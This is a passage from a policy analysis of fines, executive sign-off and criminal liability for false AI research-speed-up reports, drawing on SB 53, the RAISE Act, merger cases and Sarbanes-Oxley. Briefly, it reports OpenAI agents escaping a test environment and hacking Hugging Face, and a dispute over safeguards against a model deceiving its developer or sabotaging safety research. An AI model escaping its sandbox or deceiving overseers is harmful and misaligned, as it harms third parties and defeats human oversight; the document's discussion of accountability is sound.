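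### Fixed caps or a share of turnover

The two kinds of maximum penalty differ most for the largest companies. In the table below, Alphabet's revenue is an audited figure for the whole group. OpenAI's is an unaudited, annualised figure from its chief financial officer for the end of 2025. It was calculated by scaling up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so actual revenue for 2025 was lower.

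| Developer | Revenue | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | Maximum at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the state threshold | $500 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.6% | $15 million |
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion, annualised and unaudited | 0.005% | 0.015% | About $600 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $400 billion in 2025, audited | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | About $12 billion |

Alphabet takes in $1 million roughly every 80 seconds. Even the $58 million in the most aggressive count above would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

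The state laws, with their fixed caps, are arguably less predictable in practice than a penalty based on 3% of turnover. Under a fixed cap, a company knows the most that one violation can cost and can weigh that when it decides how much to spend on checking its reports. But the total could be $1 million or $58 million for the same four summaries. A company can work out 3% of its turnover just as easily as the maximum for one violation, provided the law is clear about whether the whole group's turnover counts.

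Proportionality is a better argument for fixed caps. If two developers submit the same false summary, the harm may be about the same, and it seems odd that one could owe hundreds of times more because its parent has a large advertising business. But fines are usually below the maximum. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to keep the fine proportionate. American courts can also strike down excessive fines under the Constitution. A high maximum mainly lets the enforcer impose a large enough fine when a very rich company reports a deliberate and serious falsehood, which a $1 million cap does not.

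Fixed caps protect smaller firms less than they seem to, because a $1 million fine is a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a big one's. The state laws protect small firms through the revenue threshold, which exempts them from fines altogether. The EU rule protects them poorly because of its fixed amount. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3% of turnover, and at €50 million it is 30%. A plain percentage would be gentler on small firms than either system's fixed sum.

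Turnover-based fines also rise automatically as companies grow, so legislators don't have to keep amending the amount in an industry where revenue can multiply within a few years. Their main weakness is that revenue can be a poor measure of what a company gains from a false report. A start-up that uses its model only in-house would have almost no turnover, however valuable its research. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead tied fines for its most serious violations to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. This method would work for a company with no sales, but it would require agreement on what the training run cost.

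Higher fines could make companies say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement that a court might later call misleading. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, and companies can't stay silent in documents whose contents the law prescribes, but the internal-use summary isn't one of those documents. If legislators raised the fines without requiring specific figures, some companies would probably write vaguer summaries.

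A percentage of sales seems the better maximum penalty for companies as large as today's leading developers, ideally with a floor based on training costs for those with few sales. The effect of any maximum on a company's behaviour also depends on how likely the company is to be caught.

### What happened when companies misled the EU about mergers

The European Commission has long had a similar rule. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Commission and answer its questions, and it can fine them for incorrect or misleading information supplied intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine was €50,000 per infringement until 2004, when the current Merger Regulation changed it to 1% of the company's worldwide turnover.

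Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is the best-known case. When Facebook notified the Commission of the deal in 2014, the Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp users, since combined data might strengthen Facebook's position. Facebook said twice, in the notification form and in answer to a request for information, that it could not do this reliably by automated means. The Commission approved the deal. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts.

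The Commission reopened the matter and found that automated matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for two infringements, which it found to be at least negligent. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The Commission took into account that Facebook had cooperated and admitted the infringements.

Under the old fixed maximum, the two infringements could have cost Facebook no more than €100,000. The fine was 1,100 times that, but only about 0.4% of Facebook's 2016 revenue and a little over a fifth of the maximum that applied to two infringements. Facebook also kept WhatsApp, which it had agreed to buy for about $19 billion. The Commission left its approval of the purchase in place because the false information had not changed its decision.

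Two later cases are closer to the problem of AI developers' research, because both involved unfinished products. In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million over its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. General Electric had told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one. A third party informed the Commission that the company was offering potential customers a much larger turbine at the time. In 2021 the Commission fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for giving incorrect or misleading information about an innovation project during its takeover by Merck.

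So a regulator can punish false statements about internal research, even years later. However, the Commission had unusually good evidence in these cases, because WhatsApp publicly announced the feature and General Electric was trying to sell its turbine. The false statements also concerned fairly definite facts, such as whether a project existed. A developer that reports a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 3 may never announce anything that contradicts that figure, and could defend its choice of method. The merger cases most strongly support comparing what a company tells the regulator with what it tells customers and investors, since that is how General Electric's false statement came to light.

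### Enforcement so far

The AI laws have a very short enforcement history. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force, and the Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. As of the beginning of December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public.

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required additional safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI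 appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

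OpenAI could face two charges under SB 53, one for failing to comply with its framework and one for falsely claiming that it had complied. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so it could protect OpenAI from the second charge but not the first. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company could still avoid liability for the claim if it believed its reading and the reading was reasonable. For one violation on each charge, the maximum penalty would total $2 million.

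The dispute also shows how much a company gains by writing the rules that bind it, since a vaguer framework makes a favourable interpretation easier to defend. A developer that defined its own speed-up figure would gain in the same way.

The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so the case depends on California's Attorney General. A representative of the Attorney General's department told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

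State officials have also confronted OpenAI over a security incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a multistate letter the following month, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was actually isolated. The letter is not a lawsuit, and in it the officials accuse OpenAI of poor safety practice rather than false reporting.

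Attorneys general can also use older laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and common law, and the allegations draw on the company's public statements. Consumer-protection law doesn't depend on a computing threshold or a definition of catastrophic risk. But it is best suited to statements that reach the public, and it would be harder to use against a false figure in a confidential summary that only a few state employees have read.

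## Executive sign-off on the Sarbanes-Oxley model

The state AI laws make companies answerable for false statements, but they don't require a particular person inside the company to vouch for a report. Congress added such a requirement to American securities law in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of every company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. A similar signature on an internal-use summary would make a specific person responsible for it.

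### What the two officers certify

Two sections of the Act require certificates. Under section 302, printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, both officers state that they have reviewed the report. They also state that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact or misleading omission, and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition.

The rest of the certificate concerns the company's controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the report. The officers accept responsibility for establishing and maintaining these controls. They certify that they designed the controls to bring material information to their attention, evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report, and included their conclusions in the report. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses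 in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

The SEC's rule under section 302 covers more than accounting. Companies must maintain and regularly evaluate controls over all the information securities law requires in their reports, according to *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

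Section 302 sets no penalty of its own. The SEC enforces it through civil cases, in which it can seek fines and bans on serving as a company officer. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC can sue an officer for certifying a false report. Under Section 304, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the two officers must repay the bonuses and profits from selling its shares that they received in the 12 months after the original report. The court in *Jensen* held that they must repay this money even if someone else committed the misconduct.

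Section 906, the criminal provision, requires a shorter certificate stating that a report containing financial statements complies with the securities reporting rules and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets penalties for officers who certify a report knowing that it falls short, but not for those who are merely careless. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine, 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer certifies the report "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

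Section 302 would be a better model than section 906 for certifying reports of a research speed-up. Its certificate covers any material fact in the report, whereas the section 906 certificate is mostly about finances, and it is unclear whether a speed-up is part of a company's "financial condition".

### The chain below the signature

A chief executive can't personally check thousands of accounting entries, so many companies use sub-certification, in which the people closer to the figures sign internal statements first. A division's accountant might confirm that its sales records are complete, and the division's head might confirm that she knows of no side deals with customers. The group's chief accountant would collect both statements before the finance chief signs. The Act does not require these statements, but they are a practical way for the officers to support what they certify about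 controls.

The same method would work for a speed-up report. The engineer who manages the usage logs could certify that the logs cover every model staff used for research. The person who ran the staff survey could certify its wording, sample and number of excluded replies. The analyst who calculated the speed-up could certify the calculation and list the other methods she tried. The head of research would then review these statements and sign one of her own, and the chief executive would sign last.

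The exceptions are the most useful part. Suppose the engineer writes that the logs omit a new internal model that staff have used for five weeks. The head of research must either correct the figure or send it up with the exception attached. Either way, a dated document shows who knew about the gap, and an investigator can ask for it years later.

This makes ignorance a weaker excuse. An officer certifies the truth of a report only "based on the officer's knowledge", so a chief executive whose staff deceived him may not have lied about the figures. But he has also certified that he designed controls to bring material information to him. That second statement can be challenged if nobody asked the engineer about missing models, and if somebody did ask and the answer reached him, he can no longer say he didn't know.

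A chain of signatures can also protect the chief executive. Forty clean sub-certificates give him good evidence that he acted honestly, even if he had made it clear that he did not want to see any exceptions.

### Evidence from financial reporting

The clearest evidence on the effect of executive signatures comes from the weeks around the Act's passage. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies, roughly those with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear to the accuracy of reports they had already filed. Anyone who could not had to explain why under oath. The deadline for most companies was August 14. Since the figures were already public, a rise in a company's share price when its officers swore to them would suggest that investors valued the oath itself.

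Researchers disagree about whether this happened. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that companies whose officers certified had positive abnormal returns, meaning that their shares did better than the wider market would predict. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, which usually means that traders worry less that others know more than they do. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the order and also found positive abnormal returns around certification. But *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined prices, trading volume and volatility, and concluded that certification was a non-event, both for companies that certified and for those that did not.

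The timing makes all three results hard to interpret. WorldCom had announced its fraud two days before the order, and President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley in the middle of the certification period. Even a clear market reaction would show only that investors trusted the figures more, not that the figures were more accurate.

Studies of later reporting are more relevant to an AI regulator. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) used company accounts from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much companies used two methods of making profits look better. One is to adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The other is to change the business itself, such as by postponing research spending until the next quarter. Use of the first method rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while use of the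 second rose after the Act.

Managers seem to have switched from a method that could make their certificates false to one that left them technically true. An AI developer could do the same by choosing convenient dates or a convenient sample. A certificate that covers only the final figure would probably encourage this.

There is also direct evidence that officers sign inaccurate statements about controls. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies that restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weaknesses while the errors were occurring, even though their managers had to assess and report on controls.

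None of these studies can isolate the effect of the signature. The same Act also created a regulator for auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, required auditors to examine controls, strengthened audit committees and protected whistleblowers. Within weeks, the certification rules applied to practically every company that files with the SEC, so there was no good comparison group. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of a decade of research, found that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that it was difficult to attribute the improvement to the Act, let alone to one part of it.

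### Scrushy and the prosecution record

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906, and they lost their first major trial under it. Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. He had certified its accounts in August 2002. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. The defence argued that these subordinates had run the fraud, hidden it from him, and were now blaming him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

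One of those finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to charges including false certification and received 27 months in prison. In 2009 a state judge in a shareholders' civil suit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Civil claimants need only show that their account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

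The acquittal is only one verdict, but it shows that a signature on a false certificate doesn't prove the signer knew it was false. Scrushy had signed the certificate, and nobody disputed that the accounts were false. The prosecution still had to prove what he knew, and it depended on witnesses with an obvious reason to lie. Signed exceptions that had reached him would have been harder to explain away.

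The SEC's civil cases can be much smaller. In 2014 it accused the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a computer-equipment company in Florida, of certifying the company's controls while concealing weaknesses they knew about. The finance chief settled for a $23,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. This kind of case suits technical reporting fairly well, because the SEC could show that the men knew about faulty procedures without first proving a huge fraud.

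### New York's choice between certifying and admitting

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, already runs a certification system. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, has applied since 2017 to banks, insurers and other companies that the department licenses. Section 500.17 requires each company to submit an annual filing by April 15, signed by its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer. If the company has no chief information security officer, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead.

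Originally, a company could only certify that it complied. One that had fallen short in some respect had no truthful version of the form to file. Since an amendment in November 2023, the signers have had a choice:

- They can certify that the company "materially complied" with the regulation in the previous calendar year, on the basis of data and documents sufficient to demonstrate it.
- They can acknowledge that it did not. They must then identify each provision it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and give a timetable for putting it right or confirm that the company has already done so.

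In both cases the company must keep the supporting records for five years and show them to the department on request. An admission doesn't protect the company from a penalty for the underlying failure, but it lets an executive who knows of a problem meet the deadline without lying, and it gives the regulator a list of things to follow up.

The department has penalised companies for untrue certificates several times, always together with other violations.

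| Company | Settlement | Penalty | Certificates at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Unum and Paul Revere (insurers) | 2021 | $1.8 million | 2018 |
| National Securities Corporation (broker) | 2021 | $3 million | 2019 |
| Carnival (cruise operator) | 2022 | $5 million | 2018 to 2020 |
| Robinhood Crypto (cryptocurrency trading) | 2022 | $30 million | 2019 |

The Robinhood penalty also covered serious failures in its anti-money-laundering programme, and none of the settlements specified a separate amount for the false certificate. The companies paid the penalties rather than the people who had signed. The department found the false certificates at First Unum, National Securities and Carnival after hackers or phishing emails compromised the companies' systems, which gave it a reason to compare the certificates with what was actually in place.

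National Securities had certified its compliance although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, an extra login check that the regulation required. An investigator can check that kind of claim fairly easily. There is no such simple test for a reported research speed-up, so New York's form would work much better for AI if executives certified the method and records behind the figure than if they certified the figure itself.

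### Who has to sign at an AI company

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a named officer to certify a developer's risk reports. The closest equivalent is the contact person in the New York and Illinois ownership filings, who answers the regulator's questions but does not vouch for an internal-use summary.

New York could probably require an executive's signature under the same rulemaking power that might let it ask for speed-up indicators. The department introduced its cybersecurity certificate by regulation, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the RAISE Act lets it adopt rules "as needed". A developer might still object that the legislature listed the duties in the Act and left out a signature.

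National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department has already opened a registration portal and set quarterly deadlines for internal-use summaries, and that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Adding a signature page to this new filing process would be a small change.

Executives at some AI developers already have to sign their companies' financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley because the companies have listed shares. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, followed in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts its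 listing in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's listing document was not a periodic report, so neither certificate applied to it. The company had published its third-quarter results before listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its first certified report should therefore be the annual report for 2026, due early in 2027.

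That report could well discuss AI research. In its listing document, Anthropic warned investors that AI systems which help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the annual report repeats such warnings, the chief executive and finance chief will be certifying that they are not misleading. Even statements about what "could" happen can be challenged as misleading. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed with a suit against Alphabet over a report that, they alleged, presented security failures as only a possibility when the company already knew of a serious flaw in its Google+ network.

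Securities law still can't replace an AI reporting law. It requires accuracy about what matters to investors, and a company can comply without publishing any speed-up figure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers risks to investors at great length but hardly mentions risks to the public, and argues for a second prospectus on public risks. Neither certificate covers the confidential summary that Anthropic sends to California, so the chief executive could certify every figure that investors see while the summary went to the state unsigned.

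### A certificate for a speed-up report

A signer can vouch for how a company produced its estimate of its research speed-up, which data it used and what else it knew, but could not honestly certify that the speed-up is exactly 1.5. The chief executive and the head of research would be the natural signers, since a finance chief may know little about the subject. Their certificate could contain the following statements, each tied to a record that might prove it false.

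| The signers certify that | Record to check |
|---|---|
| They have read the report and every exception that staff raised | Signed sub-certificates |
| The definition, baseline, sample and dates match the method filed in advance, or the report gives results under both the old and new methods | The filed method |
| The data cover all models used for research in the period, including unreleased ones | List of models and usage logs |
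| The company calculated the figure and its range from these data, as described | Code, survey replies and test results |
| To their knowledge, after asking the people listed, the report discloses every other speed-up estimate prepared for the board, investors or internal planning | Board papers, investor presentations and budgets |
| They are responsible for the controls over these records, tested them in the past 90 days, and have listed the weaknesses they found | Test reports |

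The fifth statement would probably be the most effective against understatement. Suppose a developer reports a speed-up of 1.3 but based its computing budget on a memo with an estimate of 3. The signers would have to disclose the memo's estimate and explain the difference. If they knew about the memo and signed without mentioning it, their certificate would be false whatever the true speed-up was. A regulator could prove this by comparing the memo with what they signed, without deciding which estimate is better.

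The form should also copy New York's second option, under which signers who can't make one of the statements would identify it, explain why, and give a date for fixing the problem. For example, a signer could write, "Our logs omit one internal model used since August; we will include it from the next summary." That answer would be acceptable, and much more useful than a clean certificate from a company that never checked. The developer would keep the records for five years, which would close the gap in SB 53's retention rule.

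### Scapegoats, empty forms and timid estimates

Engineers may fear, with some reason, that the chain of sub-certificates exists to find someone junior to blame. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's security before a major Russian hack. Brown had signed sub-certificates about security controls, and the SEC alleged that senior executives had relied on them, but it did not sue the chief executive or the finance chief. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

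A law can reduce the risk of blame falling on engineers by requiring the top executive to sign and barring the company from delegating the signature. Sub-certificates should cover only what each person actually handles, so that an engineer vouches for the logs but not for the reported speed-up. If she can record an exception, that record is her best protection should a superior ignore it. Without certificates, a company can still blame an engineer, and she may have no written record that she raised the problem.

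A more serious worry is that certification becomes box-ticking. A section 302 certificate has the same wording every quarter, and executives can sign it as routinely as an expense form. Rice and Weber's results suggest that many certificates about controls are wrong without anyone noticing at the time. Signing may not make executives more honest, either. A well-known 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, reported that people were more honest on forms they signed at the top. Later experiments failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

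Requiring specific statements helps, because a signer who has to list other estimates and unresolved exceptions can't reuse last quarter's text. But the list's value depends on how likely someone is to check it against the records. If a state office filed the certificates without reading them, every developer would soon submit the same text.

Certification may also make reports too cautious. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that after the Act companies used accounting discretion less to raise reported profits and recognised losses more quickly than gains. Investors may welcome this caution, since overstated profits were the problem. For a speed-up, whether a high or low figure is cautious depends on what the signer fears. If the law punishes only understatement, the signer may report an inflated figure, or a range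 from 1 to 10, which can hardly be wrong but gives the regulator almost no information. A signer who worries more about alarming the state would prefer a low figure with many qualifications.

A company might even stop writing down estimates of the speed-up so that its chief executive has nothing to disclose. Certification should therefore come with a duty to produce an estimate by a stated method, with both a central figure and a range. Avoiding estimates entirely would be difficult anyway, because a developer that spends billions on computing power for AI researchers needs some idea of what it will get for the money, and whoever approves the budget will probably want a number.

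## Criminal liability for false reports

A person can go to prison for lying in an official report, in some cases even if they didn't swear to it. The state AI laws provide only for civil fines, so a prosecutor charging a developer or an executive over a false internal-use summary would have to use older, more general offences. The best known is the federal false-statements offence, section 1001 of Title 18. It covers many more kinds of report than section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it probably doesn't cover a report sent only to a state.

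### The federal offence

Section 1001 covers matters within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government. It makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" hide a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", make a materially false statement, or use a document knowing that it contains one. The maximum prison term is normally five years. TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal cases, counted 190 convictions under the section in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to March.

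A prosecutor has to prove each of these elements beyond reasonable doubt:

- A statement or concealment. A number in a report is a statement, whether or not anyone signs it. Leaving the number out is harder to prosecute, because courts generally treat silence as concealment only if the law required the person to speak. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an appeals court overturned a federal official's concealment convictions because no clear rule had obliged him to volunteer the facts he left out when he asked for ethics advice.
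- Falsity. The statement has to be untrue.
- Materiality. The statement must be capable of influencing the recipient's decision, even if nobody there believed it.
- Knowledge and wilfulness. The person must have known that the statement was false and that making it was unlawful, though not which law forbade it. Lawyers call the required state of mind scienter. A careless mistake is not enough, whereas it can be under SB 53's civil ban.
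- Federal jurisdiction. A federal body must have authority over the matter, but the person doesn't have to know that.

### Reports that go only to a state

California's internal-use summary appears to fail the last of these tests, because a company sends it to Cal OES, a state office, under a state law that no federal agency supervises.

A false report to a state agency can still be an offence under section 1001. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a section 1001 conviction for false water-quality data sent to a state agency. The state was enforcing federal drinking-water rules, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency still had authority over the results. If Congress put a federal agency in charge of AI reporting, section 1001 would probably apply without a new criminal provision, even if states collected the reports. It already applies if a developer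 repeats a false figure in a filing with the SEC, or in a voluntary briefing to a federal agency that tests its models.

For a summary that goes only to a state, the prosecutor would need a state offence.

| State | Offence | What the prosecutor must show | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Offering a false instrument for filing (Penal Code section 115) | The person knew the document was false and offered it for filing in a public office | 3 years |
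| New York | Offering a false instrument for filing, second degree (Penal Law section 175.30) | The person knew the document contained false information and expected it to join a public office's records | 364 days |
| New York | The same, first degree (section 175.35) | In addition, an intent to defraud the state | 4 years |
| Illinois | Perjury (720 ILCS 5/32-2) | The person knowingly made a false, material statement under an oath that the law requires | 5 years |

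New York's offences fit best because their wording covers false information in general, with no separate materiality test, and a summary sent to the Department of Financial Services would clearly become part of its records. The state may not have to show that it lost money. In *People v. Kase* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a conviction where the defendant intended to frustrate the state's control over liquor licensing.

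In California, the dispute would be over whether a confidential summary is an "instrument" that a company "files". Courts once reserved the word mostly for deeds and similar documents. But in *People v. Powers* (2004), a state appeals court accepted that fishing logs sent to the wildlife department were instruments, and a periodic summary of internal AI use is fairly similar. Illinois appears to have no general offence of lying to a state agency in writing, so a false unsworn summary there would probably carry only civil penalties.

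These offences would also add enforcers, because a county district attorney can prosecute a false filing, while only the Attorney General can sue for a fine under SB 53. The district attorney would first have to learn about the summary, which Cal OES keeps confidential.

### What an oath adds

Perjury is knowingly lying under oath about something material. Since 1976, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1746, has let people sign and date a written statement declaring "under penalty of perjury" that its contents are true, in most situations where federal law calls for a sworn statement. They don't need a notary or a spoken oath. California has a similar rule.

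An oath on a federal form does not raise the maximum prison sentence, which is five years under both section 1001 and the general perjury statute, section 1621. The oath can also make a conviction harder. Under an old rule that still applies to section 1621 but not to section 1001, one witness's word is not enough to prove that the statement was false, so the prosecutor needs a second witness or other evidence.

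The oath mostly helps to prove who made the statement and what they understood. An executive who signed below the words "under penalty of perjury" can't easily claim that the figure was somebody else's, or that she didn't know lying was illegal. In Illinois, an oath could also make a false summary a crime, but only if the law required the oath.

California also has an unusual rule, in section 125 of its Penal Code, that treats a person who states something without qualification, not knowing whether it is true, as if they knew it was false. A chief executive who swore that the speed-up was 1.5 but had no idea what it was could therefore commit perjury. A sincere belief in the figure would still be a defence, even if mistaken.

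### California's abandoned perjury clause

In 2024, California came close to making AI executives certify, under penalty of perjury, that their companies complied with the safety rules in SB 1047. The June text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required this certification every year from developers of the most expensive models. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it, describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them, and explain how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed.

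An earlier version also let developers claim an exemption for less capable models if they justified it under penalty of perjury before training. Start-up founder Chris Lengerich said it was impossible to know a model's hazards at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The committee's June amendments removed this exemption but kept the annual certificate.

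Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener (2024), called this a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, so a good-faith mistake or an incorrect prediction about a model would not be perjury.

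The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz replied a month later in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It accepted that perjury requires knowledge of the facts, but objected that the bill made officers swear to imprecise judgements about risk. It argued that an officer who left out a dire but unlikely consequence might be prosecuted, so lawyers would advise start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It also argued that only large companies could easily afford the lawyers.

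Wiener was right about the law. The vagueness that Andreessen Horowitz complained of would usually help a defendant, because it is hard to prove that a vague judgement is a lie. But the firm's point about behaviour is stronger, because people also fear investigations that end without a conviction. Even an honest signer might therefore follow the lawyers' advice.

On August 15, 2024, Wiener amended the bill to remove the perjury penalty, among other changes. Some believed the changes would weaken the bill but improve its chances in the Assembly (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by one of the bill's sponsors (Calvin), presents them as a response to stakeholders' concerns. The amendments replaced certifications with "statements of compliance" submitted to the Attorney General, which existing law on false documents would cover.

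Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that replacing the perjury clause probably mattered little, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. It also noted a fear that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the charge. It said the clause was replaced by California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government, but section 115, a criminal provision, might also have applied.

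A less noticed amendment, which may have been more important for accurate reporting, limited the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. If an official had caught a false statement of compliance before anything went wrong, the bill itself might have provided no penalty. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, does not require sworn statements.

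### True statements that mislead

A company can mislead a regulator under oath without committing perjury. The leading case concerns Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company went bankrupt. At a hearing, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal Swiss account for about five years.

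A jury convicted Samuel Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the federal perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, does not cover a literally true answer that fails to address the question, even if the witness intends to mislead. The questioner has to notice the evasion and ask again.

That reasoning fits a courtroom better than a written report. Nobody cross-examines an internal-use summary, and a regulator might not notice an evasion for years. Lower courts have nonetheless also accepted literal truth as a defence to false-statement charges under section 1001. The defence doesn't protect someone who hides a fact the law required them to disclose, because section 1001 covers concealment separately. Ambiguous questions cause similar problems for prosecutors, according to *Perjury Cases*,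 the Justice Department's guide for them. For example, a question about a company's "research speed-up" is ambiguous if the form doesn't define the term.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had taken out three loans from a bank that later failed. He told representatives of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the debt, that he had borrowed $110,000. One loan was for that amount, but the three totalled $219,000, according to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025).

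Prosecutors charged him under section 1014, which forbids knowingly false statements made to influence the agency. The lower courts thought a misleading statement was enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the section uses only the word "false" and a misleading statement can be true.

The ruling has limits. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's own statement was false, according to the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*. A statement can be both misleading and false, and listeners may understand "I borrowed $110,000" as a claim about the total. The decision also interprets section 1014, which, unlike section 1001, has no concealment provision.

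Both cases matter less for civil fines, because the bans in the three state AI laws also cover misleading statements.

### What a company knows

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have also held companies criminally liable for crimes that employees, even quite junior ones, commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a single compliance officer knew that a speed-up figure was false and submitted it to protect the company, courts would attribute that knowledge to the company.

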